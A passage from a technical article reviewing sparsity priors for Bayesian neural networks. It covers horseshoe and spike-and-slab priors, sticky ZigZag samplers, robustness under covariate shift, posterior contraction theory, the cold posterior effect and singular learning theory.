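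Ghosh and colleagues approximated the posterior by variational inference, which picks a family of simple distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. Under this prior a tiny scale forces tiny weights, and an approximation that treats weights and scales as independent misses that dependence. Writing each weight as its scale times a standard Gaussian variable makes the scale and that variable independent before any data arrive. In a test on data from a network with two hidden units, this version switched off all but two of 15 units. The version with the original weights struggled to recover the structure, and a plain Gaussian prior did not shrink any units towards zero.

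The MNIST experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 400, 800 or 1,200 units each. The horseshoe networks used only a fraction of their units and made fewer errors than networks with a Gaussian prior. They did about as well as networks whose prior mixed a narrow and a wide Gaussian for each weight. They did worse than a method that used a Gaussian prior with a richer posterior approximation, so the approximation can matter as much as the prior.

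For their most practical result, Ghosh and colleagues trained networks of 500 units to predict the outcome of actions in a simulated navigation task, then used each network as a simulator for learning a policy. Replacing a standard Gaussian model with a regularised horseshoe model cut the prediction error from 0.187 to 0.058 and raised the average reward from 975 to 995. Here too, the prior may account for only part of the improvement, because the horseshoe model also used a better approximation to the posterior, which they found could improve the fit even under a Gaussian prior.

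Switched-off units still have tiny nonzero weights, so removing them requires a threshold. The researchers removed a unit if its scale had more than a 90% probability of being below 0.001, or below 0.00001 for one large data set. This is better than using a single estimate of the scale because it accounts for uncertainty, but the user has to choose both the probability and the cutoff.

A unit that survives may still need only a few of its inputs. In February 2026, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, addressed this by giving each unit a variance budget to divide among its incoming weights:

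$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\;\tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}), \qquad \sum_k \xi_{jk} = 1$$

All units in the layer have the same $\tau$, unit $j$ has its own scale $\lambda_j$, and the shares $\xi_{jk}$ follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over positive numbers that sum to 1. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how unequal the shares are. The effective number of inputs can be measured by one over the expected sum of squared shares. With 100 inputs and $\alpha = 0.01$, this number is about 2, so about two inputs get most of the budget. It is about 50 with $\alpha = 1$ and 99 with $\alpha = 100$, where the division is close to equal. If the division is equal and the scales are half-Cauchy, the prior is again a horseshoe on whole units.

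For a given $\lambda_j$, a unit's weights share a fixed total prior variance, so a larger share for one input leaves less for the others. But $\lambda_j$ is itself random. If it has heavy tails, a large draw raises the variance of all the unit's weights at once, which can outweigh the effect of sharing. In experiments, networks with these priors were easier to prune and had substantially fewer effective parameters, with competitive accuracy. The gains were clearest on fairly small data sets with correlated inputs. Like the horseshoe, the Dirichlet priors give no probability to exact zeros.

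### Weights that the data leave alone

Exact zeros can also make predictions more robust to changes in the inputs. In MNIST images the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them are multiplied by zero and don't affect the likelihood. If the prior makes these weights independent of the others, their posterior is as spread out as their prior, whereas the MAP estimate sets them to zero, as shown earlier for a Laplace prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that this spread can harm predictions when the test inputs differ from the training data.

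The difference does not affect predictions on images like those in the training set. But if a test image has noise in its corners, each posterior sample multiplies that noise by random weights, while the MAP network is unaffected. Suppose that 100 pixels are always black in training, that their weights have a standard deviation of 0.071, and that the test noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise then adds a random term with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}\times 0.071\times 0.5 \approx 0.36$ to the input of every first-layer unit. Under a spike-and-slab prior with the same slab and $\theta = 0.05$, the posterior for these weights also equals their prior, but 95% of them are zero, which reduces the standard deviation of the added term to 0.08.

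The effect can be large. Izmailov and colleagues report that averaging a 20-layer image classifier over the posterior made it over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. On heavily pixelated photographs, however, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network. In their own tests on MNIST, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing on images with added fog or brightness, while an ensemble of ten MAP networks stayed above 90%. Student-t priors did not solve the problem either, because a different continuous density still gives the uninformed weights random values.

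Black pixels are the simplest case in which the training data leave some combinations of weights unconstrained. If two pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and under a Gaussian prior the difference keeps its full prior spread. A spike at zero helps less in this case, because at least one of the two weights has to be nonzero for the network to use the pixels. Izmailov and colleagues instead propose a Gaussian prior that is narrow in the directions in which the training inputs do not vary. This prior does not make weights exactly zero, but the combinations of weights that the data do not constrain stay small.

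Sharing a scale across a unit's weights doesn't help with black pixels unless the whole unit switches off, because an active unit has a large scale that also applies to the weights the data doesn't inform.

### Sampling with exact zeros

Efficient samplers for neural networks follow the gradient of the log posterior density, but the point mass in a spike-and-slab prior has no gradient. Researchers had therefore used these priors in deep networks mostly through approximations. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (October 2026), Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues sampled a posterior under such a prior by letting weights stop at zero and later start moving again.

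Their main method builds on the ZigZag sampler, in which every weight moves at constant speed, up or down. At random times one weight reverses direction. If $U$ is the negative log posterior and $v_j = \pm 1$ is the direction of weight $j$, that weight reverses at the rate

$$\max\!\left(v_j\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_j},\;0\right)$$

A weight moving towards higher posterior density keeps going, and one moving away turns back sooner where the slope is steeper. Over a long run, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

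In the sticky version, a weight that reaches zero freezes there. It thaws after a random time and continues in the direction it was going. The waiting time is exponential with rate

$$\kappa = \frac{\theta\,p_{\text{slab}}(0)}{1-\theta}$$

where $p_{\text{slab}}(0)$ is the height of the slab at zero. The one-weight example shows why this works. With $\theta = 0.5$ and a slab of unit width, $\kappa$ is 0.40, so a freeze lasts 2.5 units of time on average. If $z = 0.3$, the weight reaches zero about once every 4.3 units of time and is frozen for 58% of the run. If $z = 3$, it gets there only once every 19 units and is frozen for 13%. These are the probabilities from the formula above. The data affect how often a weight arrives at zero, and the prior alone sets how long it stays.

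Williams's pruning rule also froze weights at zero, but permanently. Here, a weight set to zero can become nonzero again if changes in the other weights make it useful.

Simulating the reversals requires an upper bound on their rate, and this bound has no simple formula for a neural network. Arnstad and colleagues compute one numerically over short stretches of the path. The sampler is exact in the long run only if the bound always holds, and they can check it only when the sampler proposes a reversal. They found no violations in their regression experiments. On a linear regression with 20 inputs, the sticky samplers matched an exact method's probabilities of coefficients being zero, to within sampling error.

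The main benchmark was predicting Boston house prices. The smaller network had one hidden layer of 50 units and the larger had three. The table gives test errors in thousands of dollars, averaged over five random splits of the data. NUTS is a standard sampler for continuous posteriors, and the variational method approximates the spike-and-slab posterior.

| Method | $\theta$ | Zeros, smaller | Error, smaller | Zeros, larger | Error, larger |
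|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS, Gaussian prior | – | none | 2.86 | none | 2.73 |
| ZigZag, Gaussian prior | – | none | 2.88 | none | 2.78 |
| Sticky ZigZag | 0.3 | 67% | 2.97 | 69% | 2.90 |
| Sticky ZigZag | 0.1 | 86% | 3.07 | 89% | 2.99 |
| Variational | 0.3 | 86% | 3.27 | 88% | 3.62 |

A second sticky sampler, the Boomerang, which moves the weights along ellipses, produced 85% and 87% zeros at $\theta = 0.1$. Sparsity slightly reduced accuracy. The sticky ZigZag's errors were 0.09 to 0.26 higher than those of the two dense samplers in the table, but the standard errors were about 0.2, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. On one simulated data set, a flat curve with a sharp bump, the sticky samplers were more accurate, with an error of 0.109 against 0.115 or 0.116 for dense sampling, and the dense networks wiggled on the flat parts. Dense sampling was slightly better on two other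 simulated curves.

On the Boston housing data, the share of weights set to zero stayed close to $1-\theta$ as the researchers varied $\theta$ from 0.01 to 0.9. The user in effect chose that share by choosing $\theta$, so the zeros reveal little about house prices. The data had more influence in small networks on other problems. For example, when predicting the energy needs of buildings with $\theta = 0.1$, the ZigZag set only 62% of the weights to zero, compared with the 90% given by $1-\theta$.

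For MNIST, they sampled a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and the convolutional network LeNet-5, with $\theta = 0.05$. They started the sticky samplers from a MAP network after pruning and freezing its small weights.

| Method | Zeros, fully connected | Accuracy | Zeros, LeNet-5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 98.4% | none | 99.1% |
| Dense ZigZag | none | 97.6% | none | 99.2% |
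| Pruned MAP (starting point) | 91% | 98.2% | 89% | 99.1% |
| Sticky ZigZag | 98% | 98.0% | 92% | 99.0% |
| Sticky Boomerang | 98% | 97.7% | 94% | 98.8% |

Every sampler came within 0.8 percentage points of the accuracy of standard training, and the dense ZigZag had the largest gap. The sticky samplers kept 92% to 98% of the weights at zero. However, most of those weights were already zero in the pruned starting network, which was at least as accurate and gave better probabilities for the correct digits.

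The experiment supports the account of the black pixels. In the fully connected network, only 5% of the weights attached to them were nonzero in the sticky samples, exactly the share expected under the prior, while all were nonzero in the dense samples. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images, the sticky ZigZag was clearly more accurate than the dense one, but less accurate than standard training or either MAP network. The two samplers were about equally robust in LeNet-5, which applies the same small filters at every position and so has no weights tied to a single pixel.

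The MNIST results come from single runs that the researchers did not expect to converge, and small batches of data made the sampling approximate. They tested convergence more carefully on one split of the Boston data, with four runs started from different MAP estimates. In the smaller network, the runs agreed, except that one Boomerang setting mixed slowly. In the larger one, the ZigZag runs agreed but moved slowly, and the Boomerang runs stayed near their starting points. All the samplers explore the region around one MAP estimate, so a single run cannot show how the zeros differ between distant peaks of the posterior.

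### What the theory guarantees

Theorists judge these priors by their contraction rate, the speed at which the posterior gathers around the true function as data accumulate. In *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, Polson and Ročková (2018) established a contraction rate for deep ReLU networks with a spike-and-slab prior. Their slab is uniform between −1 and 1 rather than Gaussian. They also put a prior on the total number of nonzero weights, with probability falling exponentially as that number grows, and make all patterns with the same number of nonzero weights equally likely.

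Suppose that the true function has $p$ inputs and smoothness $\beta$, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The posterior then concentrates within a distance of order

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$$

of that function, apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can do better in the worst case. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 2$, and ignoring constants, the distance is 0.025 for one input and 0.27 for ten. The user does not need to know $\beta$, because the posterior adapts to it by settling on networks of a suitable size. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) takes up the harder question of error bars. It studies when the posterior for a single summary of the function becomes approximately Gaussian around an efficient estimate.

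A spike is not necessary for the optimal rate. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, obtain nearly the same rates with independent heavy-tailed weights, none of them zero. Their network can have far more weights than it needs. For $n = 10{,}000$ it would have at least ten hidden layers of 100 units, about 90,000 weights. The prior prevents overfitting by making almost all of them minute. In its simplest form, every weight has a scale slightly below

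$$e^{-(\log n)^2} \approx 10^{-37}$$

A Cauchy prior that narrow still gives a weight of size 1 a probability of about $10^{-37}$. This is a penalty of 85 on the log scale, which 10,000 examples can outweigh. Under a Laplace prior of the same width, the penalty would be about $10^{37}$. The argument therefore requires heavy tails, and its conditions exclude both Laplace and Gaussian priors.

Such a scale is near the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Castillo and Egels also allow scales that shrink with a unit's position in its layer, from about 1 for the first unit to 0.005 for the tenth. They suggest these scales may work better with small samples.

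Their main theorems concern a tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. They extend the results to the ordinary posterior only by adding a particular prior on the noise variance. The horseshoe prior does not meet their conditions because its density is infinite at zero, although they expect the approach to extend to it.

These results measure error only on inputs like those in the training data, where a black pixel's weight has no effect. A posterior can therefore contract at the best possible rate and still fail on noisy images. The theorems also describe the exact posterior or, in Castillo and Egels's case, a specific variational approximation to it, so they don't show that a sampler will reach it in a reasonable time.

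### Sampling, approximations and thresholds

The main objection to the sticky samplers is that they are slow. A run took about 30 minutes for the smaller Boston network, 2.5 to 4.5 hours for the larger one and 16 hours for each MNIST network, though all these networks are tiny by current standards. For the same number of slope evaluations, the dense ZigZag produced about 20 times fewer effectively independent samples than NUTS on the smaller Boston network and 50 times fewer on the larger. This inefficiency is partly a consequence of using a method that can handle the spike, which NUTS cannot.

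Variational approximations avoid the long simulation but lose accuracy. The variational method in the Boston table treats every weight as independent, although weights in a network usually depend on one another. At about the same sparsity, its error on the larger network was 3.62, compared with 2.99 for the sticky ZigZag. It also had higher errors than the sticky samplers on all the benchmark data sets. Tuning its noise level separately narrowed but did not close the gap on the larger networks. The independence assumption, rather than variational inference itself, may explain the higher errors. Ghosh and colleagues found that an approximation linking weights to their scales shrank unneeded units more strongly, and more consistently between runs, than one that treated them as independent.

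Continuous priors with a threshold are easier to fit because ordinary gradient methods apply. The threshold matters least when the scales of active and inactive units are clearly separated, as they often were in the horseshoe networks. Otherwise, the number of units removed depends on the threshold. In either case, the posterior assigns zero probability to a weight being exactly zero.

The spike and slab replaces that cut-off with $\theta$, which has a clearer meaning but can determine the sparsity almost as directly. Polson and Ročková's prior on the number of nonzero weights lets the data influence the overall sparsity. Arnstad and colleagues kept $\theta$ fixed in their networks and suggest giving it its own prior in future work.

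## Which networks a Bayesian procedure favours under each prior

A spike-and-slab prior states directly how many weights should be zero. Gaussian and Laplace priors do not, but they still rank networks that fit the data equally well. Suppose that a linear unit has four weights and a single training example, with input (3, 1, 1, 1) and target 6. The weight vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give exactly 6. Their squares both sum to 4, so a Gaussian prior gives them the same density. Their absolute values sum to 2 and 4, so under a Laplace prior the first has a higher density by a factor of

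$$\frac{\exp(-2\lambda_1)}{\exp(-4\lambda_1)} = \exp(2\lambda_1)$$

This factor is 2.7 for $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and about 1.4 million for $\lambda_1 = 7.07$. The elastic-net prior gives the same factor, because its Gaussian part cancels. Among all exact fits, the Laplace density is highest at (2, 0, 0, 0) and the Gaussian density is highest at (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

These comparisons are between single points, but a posterior assigns probability to regions. Suppose that all the weight vectors in a small box around each solution fit about equally well, and that the box around (1, 1, 1, 1) is twice as wide in each of the four directions, so its volume is 16 times as large. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the box around (1, 1, 1, 1) has about six times the posterior probability of the other box, even though its density is lower. Volume matters more as the number of weights grows. With 1,000 weights, a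 region 10% wider in every direction has about $10^{41}$ times the volume.

### The prior over functions

Since a weight has no meaning on its own, Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, judges a weight prior by the prior over functions that it implies. For a network that classifies a fixed set of inputs, the prior probability of a function $f$ is the total prior probability of all the weights that compute it:

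$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[f_{\mathbf{w}} = f]\;p(\mathbf{w})\,d\mathbf{w}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the weights $\mathbf{w}$ compute $f$ and 0 otherwise.

Take a unit with three inputs, each +1 or −1, that outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$. If one weight is larger in size than the other two combined, the unit copies that input or reverses it. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, possibly with some inputs reversed. That makes six copying functions and eight votes. Under a Laplace prior the sizes of the weights are exponentially distributed, so

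$$P(|w_1| > |w_2| + |w_3|) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda_1(|w_2|+|w_3|)}\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

and the unit copies some input with probability 3/4. Under a Gaussian prior, the same probability is the share of all directions in three-dimensional space in which one coordinate dominates, about 65%.

| Prior | Copies one input | Takes a vote | Odds of one copying function against one vote |
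|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65% | 35% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Laplace | 75% | 25% | 4 to 1 |

Both priors favour functions that ignore two of the inputs, although neither sets a weight to zero. The Laplace prior favours them somewhat more. Its strength $\lambda_1$ does not affect this preference, because multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the sign of the sum unchanged. The factor of $\exp(2\lambda_1)$ between two densities can therefore greatly overstate how much the prior favours one function over another.

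Suppose the unit is trained on the six inputs where $x_1$ agrees with the majority, each with its correct label, $x_1$. The only functions the unit can compute that match all six examples are copying $x_1$ and taking a majority vote. If the likelihood is 1 for a function that matches every example and 0 otherwise, the posterior odds between these two equal the prior odds. The posterior probability of copying is then 80% under the Laplace prior and 71% under the Gaussian.

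Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, measured how often networks with randomly drawn weights compute each Boolean function, which maps a string of zeros and ones to a single zero or one. In one experiment, every first-layer weight was −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, so each would appear about 1,500 times in 100 million draws if they were equally likely. But 631 never appeared, and the most common was a constant function. A uniform prior over weights can thus be far from uniform over functions.

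The width of a Gaussian prior can also change which functions it favours. Mingard compared tanh networks with ten layers and seven inputs at two weight scales. At a scale of 1, the prior strongly favoured simple functions, and the trained networks generalised well when the target was simple. At a scale of 8, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, the prior favoured simple functions much less strongly, and the networks generalised poorly. Both priors were Gaussian, so knowing the prior's family was not enough to predict the result.

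### Very wide networks

Neal studied what happens to the prior over functions as a hidden layer grows. With $H$ hidden units, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{H} v_k h_k(x)$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the output of unit $k$. If the outgoing weights $v_k$ are independent Gaussians with variance proportional to $1/H$, the central limit theorem leads to the Gaussian process described earlier as $H$ grows. No single hidden unit matters in that limit, because each contributes a vanishing share of the output.

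The theorem requires only a finite variance, which a Laplace prior has, so single units continue to matter only if the tails are much heavier. The natural examples are stable distributions, such as the Cauchy. A sum of independent draws from a stable distribution has the same shape as one draw, apart from its scale. Der and Lee (2005), in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, show that a network whose outgoing weights have a stable prior converges to a stable process rather than a Gaussian process.

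The table gives the average share of the total squared outgoing weight that belongs to the single largest weight.

| Prior on outgoing weights | 10,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.16% | 0.0025% |
| Laplace | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Cauchy | 63% | 63% |

Under a Laplace prior, the largest weight has three or four times the share it has under a Gaussian, but both shares go to zero. A horseshoe prior on each weight behaves like a Cauchy prior in this respect, because its density also falls like $1/w^2$.

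Fortuin notes in his review that if the prior converges, the posterior also converges under mild conditions. Gaussian and Laplace priors of equal variance on a layer's outgoing weights should therefore give nearly the same Bayesian predictions for a fixed data set if the layer is wide enough.

*α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) extends the stable limits to deep networks. Neal thought that the most interesting priors for deep networks would combine Gaussian and heavy-tailed layers. However, *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that Gaussian processes allow straightforward posterior calculations, while weights of unbounded variance pose their own challenges. Real networks have layers of finite width, and Vladimirova and colleagues showed that their deeper units keep heavy tails at any such width.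 The choice between a Gaussian and a Laplace prior may therefore still affect these networks' predictions.

### What trained weights look like

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for a better prior by examining the weights of networks after ordinary training. They trained the networks without a penalty so that no assumed prior would shape the weights.

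In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. The same was true of a small convolutional network. In ResNet20, a deeper convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the weights in the early layers had heavy tails and those in the later layers were close to Gaussian. Weights for neighbouring pixels within a filter were also strongly correlated, which no prior with independent weights can represent.

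Fortuin and colleagues cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent can itself produce heavy-tailed weights, so finding such tails in trained networks does not prove that a heavy-tailed prior is right. They therefore tested the priors directly, by sampling the posteriors of Bayesian networks with a gradient-based Markov chain method. They ran five chains for each setting, took 300 samples from each and discarded the first 50.

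They also varied the temperature $T$ of the posterior:

$$p_T(\mathbf{w}\mid D) \propto \left[p(D\mid\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w})\right]^{1/T}$$

The ordinary posterior has $T = 1$. Lowering $T$ concentrates the probability around the peaks without moving them. At $T = 0.1$, the procedure in effect counts every example ten times and narrows the prior by a factor of 3.2 for a Gaussian and 10 for a Laplace. For a weight that the data do not constrain, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 becomes $0.2\sqrt{T}$ under a Gaussian and $0.2\,T$ under a Laplace. At $T = 0.01$ these are 0.02 and 0.002, so lowering $T$ brings samples from a Laplace posterior much closer to a sparse network.

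If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampler is accurate, the posterior at temperature $T = 1$ should predict best on average. In practice, Bayesian networks often predict better at lower temperatures. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect, and Wenzel and colleagues suggested that Gaussian priors might be one of its main causes.

| Network | Better prior for prediction | Cold posterior effect |
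|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Laplace or Student-t | Gone or reversed with these priors |
| Small convolutional | Gaussian, slightly better with correlations | Present with both Gaussian priors |
| ResNet20 | Gaussian with correlations | Slightly stronger with correlations |

In the fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors gave lower test error and higher probability for the correct labels than the Gaussian prior, except for the Student-t prior on MNIST at low temperatures. The results for uncertainty were mixed. With heavy-tailed priors, calibration, which measures how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, was worse on MNIST and better on FashionMNIST. Networks with these priors detected images from a different data set about as well as those with the Gaussian in the MNIST experiments, but less well in the FashionMNIST experiments.

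A prior that matches the histogram of trained weights can still predict worse than one that doesn't. In the small convolutional networks, the trained weights also looked like Laplace draws, but Gaussian priors predicted better in almost all cases. The difference was small at $T = 1$ and grew as the temperature fell. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold posterior effect in these networks, but only because their performance got worse at low temperatures. In ResNet20, the correlated prior improved predictions most at low temperatures, so it increased the effect. On standard regression problems, heavy-tailed priors gave little or no benefit.

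### Rival explanations of the cold posterior effect

The results for fully connected networks support the view that a wrong prior can cause the cold posterior effect. A wrong likelihood could also cause it, and Fortuin and colleagues consider this explanation, due to Laurence Aitchison, plausible for large image models. Curators filter and clean image data sets. If they include an image only when several people agree on its label, that label is stronger evidence than the usual likelihood assumes. Counting each example more than once, as a cold posterior does, would then partly correct the error.

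Data augmentation raises a related problem because practitioners often train on shifted or mirrored copies of each image, which are not independent examples. When Fortuin and colleagues trained ResNet20 without augmentation, the effect almost disappeared. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Izmailov and colleagues that also traced most of the effect to augmentation, but they cite later work in which the effect persisted under a more principled Bayesian treatment of the copies.

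Two 2026 papers find a further cause in the approximation to the posterior. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) study approximations that treat every weight as an independent Gaussian. They prove that in linear regression with a spherical Gaussian prior, predictions from such an approximation are at least as uncertain, on average over the training inputs, as those from the exact posterior, and usually more uncertain.

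For example, suppose a model has two weights, the prior variances and the noise variance are all 1, and 100 examples all have the input (1, 1). The data tightly constrain the sum of the weights but do not constrain their difference.

| Variance | Exact posterior | Independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| Prediction at (1, 1) | 0.0100 | 0.0198 |
| Prediction at (1, −1) | 2 | 0.0198 |

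The approximation gives each weight far too little variance, but gives predictions too much variance at inputs like the training data. Lowering the temperature to about 0.5 halves its variances and corrects the uncertainty at (1, 1). This is a cold posterior effect with the correct prior and likelihood and no data augmentation. Cooling makes the error at (1, −1) worse, and Odgers and colleagues find that warm posteriors can be better for inputs unlike the training data.

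In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported tests of four priors with several approximations on three image data sets, without augmentation and at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. For a given approximation, the accuracy curves for Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors nearly coincided. The approximation mattered much more. Methods that treat weights as independent Gaussians had a strong cold posterior effect and the lowest accuracy. The effect was weaker for ensembles whose members repel one another to stay different, and these often did at least as well as ordinary training.

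These results do not contradict those for fully connected networks. Fortuin and colleagues used a sampler that can follow the shape of the posterior, and they also found little sensitivity to the prior when they switched to approximating the posterior with independent Gaussians. A Gaussian approximation cannot reproduce the sharp peak that a Laplace prior gives the posterior, so it may hide a difference in the exact posterior. Cheng and colleagues also kept the scale of each prior fixed, so their comparison provides little evidence about well-tuned priors. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) found a similar difference between methods on film reviews, with a strong effect for Gaussian approximations and a very mild one for gradient-based sampling.

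In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the prior seems to matter more. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) trained Bayesian networks to predict future rewards in small versions of Atari games. Lower temperatures gave better scores, even in the game where they had tuned the method at $T = 1$. In networks trained on 18 other tasks, the weights fitted a Laplace distribution much better than a Gaussian. A Laplace prior improved performance, and a prior learned from the weights of networks trained on other tasks improved it further. The likelihood was also wrong, because the prediction errors were not Gaussian as assumed.

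*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data too loosely. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a prior is, because a badly wrong prior that leads to overfitting produces no effect.

### The prior's influence as data accumulate

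Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes what a posterior favours when the data set is large and the network stays the same size. Its main quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. A region of weight space with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. For $n$ examples, the free energy is

$$n L_n + \Lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{bounded terms}$$

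where $L_n$ is the average loss at the best weights in the region. The learning coefficient $\Lambda$ measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the required accuracy rises, and the whole number $m$ makes a finer distinction between regions with the same $\Lambda$. If the prior is smooth and positive near the best weights, it affects only the bounded terms.

With one weight whose best value is zero and a misfit of $\frac{n}{2}w^2$, we can see where each part comes from:

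$$\int e^{-nw^2/2}\,p(w)\,dw \approx p(0)\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log n - \log p(0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

An ordinary weight thus adds 1/2 to $\Lambda$. The prior matters only through its density at zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that density is 2.0 for a Gaussian and 3.5 for a Laplace, so the penalty is 0.57 lower under the Laplace prior for any $n$. The Laplace prior's kink at zero does not change the leading term, because the density there is finite and positive.

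Many weights in a network are not ordinary in this sense. If the misfit rises like $w^4$ instead of $w^2$, the weight adds only 1/4 to $\Lambda$. If two weights affect the output only through their product $uv$, and the best product is zero, the misfit is flat along both axes. The pair then has $\Lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. With 10,000 examples, its penalty is about $4.6 - 2.2 = 2.4$, compared with 9.2 for two ordinary weights. Statisticians call such solutions degenerate. Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior puts more probability on the more degenerate ones when there is enough data.

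A prior can change the leading term if it has a spike or a strong enough pole at zero. The table gives the penalty for an ordinary weight whose best value is zero, leaving out constants.

| Prior near zero | Cost | 10,000 examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or Laplace | $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Horseshoe | $\frac{1}{2}\log n - \log\log n$ | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| Density proportional to $\lvert w\rvert^{-1/2}$ | $\frac{1}{4}\log n$ | 2.3 | 4.6 |
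| Point mass at zero | none | 0 | 0 |

The horseshoe prior's density goes to infinity at zero, but only logarithmically, so the probability that a weight lies within ε of zero still vanishes as ε shrinks, slightly more slowly than under a Gaussian or L1 prior. A spike at zero prevents this by giving positive probability to a weight of exactly zero.

A prior that changes with $n$ can also affect the leading terms. Two examples are the extremely narrow prior of Castillo and Egels and the Laplace prior implied by a fixed L1 coefficient on an averaged loss. The Laplace prior's penalty on a nonzero weight grows in proportion to $n$, so more data never make it negligible.

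The bounded terms can also be large. If 1,000 weights have a best value of zero, the advantage of 0.57 per weight adds up to 570, far more than a few degenerate directions contribute. The theory assumes a fixed network and an amount of data that grows without limit, but many networks have more weights than training examples.

### Simplicity and the number of weights

A preference for short descriptions, with the number of nonzero weights as a rough measure of length, only partly explains which networks Bayesian inference favours, as we can see from the free energy. For instance, a machine might learn computer programs from examples of their output and misread each symbol of a program with some small probability. These probabilities are its adjustable parameters, and they are all zero for the correct program.

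If a single misreading of a symbol can spoil the answer, the misfit grows like the square of that symbol's error probability $\varepsilon$, and the symbol adds 1/2 to $\Lambda$. If the program still gives the right answer after up to $s$ misreadings of the symbol during a run, the misfit grows no faster than $\varepsilon^{s+2}$ near zero, and the symbol adds at most $1/(s+2)$. With $n = 10{,}000$ examples and $s = 1$, the symbol adds at most 3.1 to $\Lambda \ln n$, instead of 4.6. So the posterior can favour a program that corrects its own errors over one of the same length and with the same outputs that doesn't.

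The same reasoning applies to sparsity. If the misfit separates into one term per weight, four weights that each add 1/2 produce a larger total misfit than five that each add 1/3. A posterior can therefore favour a network with more nonzero weights if its output is less sensitive to each one. Nobody has established whether ordinary training also favours this kind of error correction.

### From Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent

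Most networks are trained by gradient descent on a penalised loss, which finds one weight vector and does not measure volumes. Suppose that training the unit with three inputs requires the weighted sum to have the right sign and a size of at least 1 on all six examples. The L1 and L2 penalties are then both smallest at (1, 0, 0), so the trained unit copies the first input under either penalty, whereas the two posteriors gave probabilities of 20% and 29% to the majority vote.

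For wide networks, Mingard finds that training with stochastic gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference, in that it tends to find functions with high posterior probability. This is probably because functions with large volumes are easier to reach from a random starting point. The approximation breaks down when training substantially changes the hidden units to suit the task. Fortuin explains that in the limit of infinite width, gradient descent and Bayesian inference both give Gaussian processes, but with different kernels. A kernel is the function that determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together.

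Mingard also tested how weight decay affects the preference for simple functions, using the network whose first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit represents a condition such as "$x_1$ is true and $x_3$ is false", and the output is true if any of the conditions holds. The complexity $K(f)$ of a function is the number of variables in the shortest such formula. It corresponds to the smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights that can compute the function. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ changes the posterior to approximately

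$$P_\lambda(f\mid D) \propto e^{-\lambda K(f)}\,P_0(f\mid D)$$

where $P_0$ is the posterior without weight decay. The approximation assumes that the smallest network for each function dominates its probability.

The experiments used parity functions of seven inputs, which are true when an odd number of the first $k$ inputs are true. The shortest formula for $k = 4$ has eight conditions of four variables each. A sampler without weight decay found a fairly simple version of this function, and with weight decay it found the shortest formula. Weight decay improved accuracy on new inputs for $k$ up to 4. For larger $k$, the target's prior probability was too low for weight decay to compensate, and for $k = 7$ more training data reduced accuracy. A greedy search that resembles gradient descent gave learning curves similar to the sampler's.

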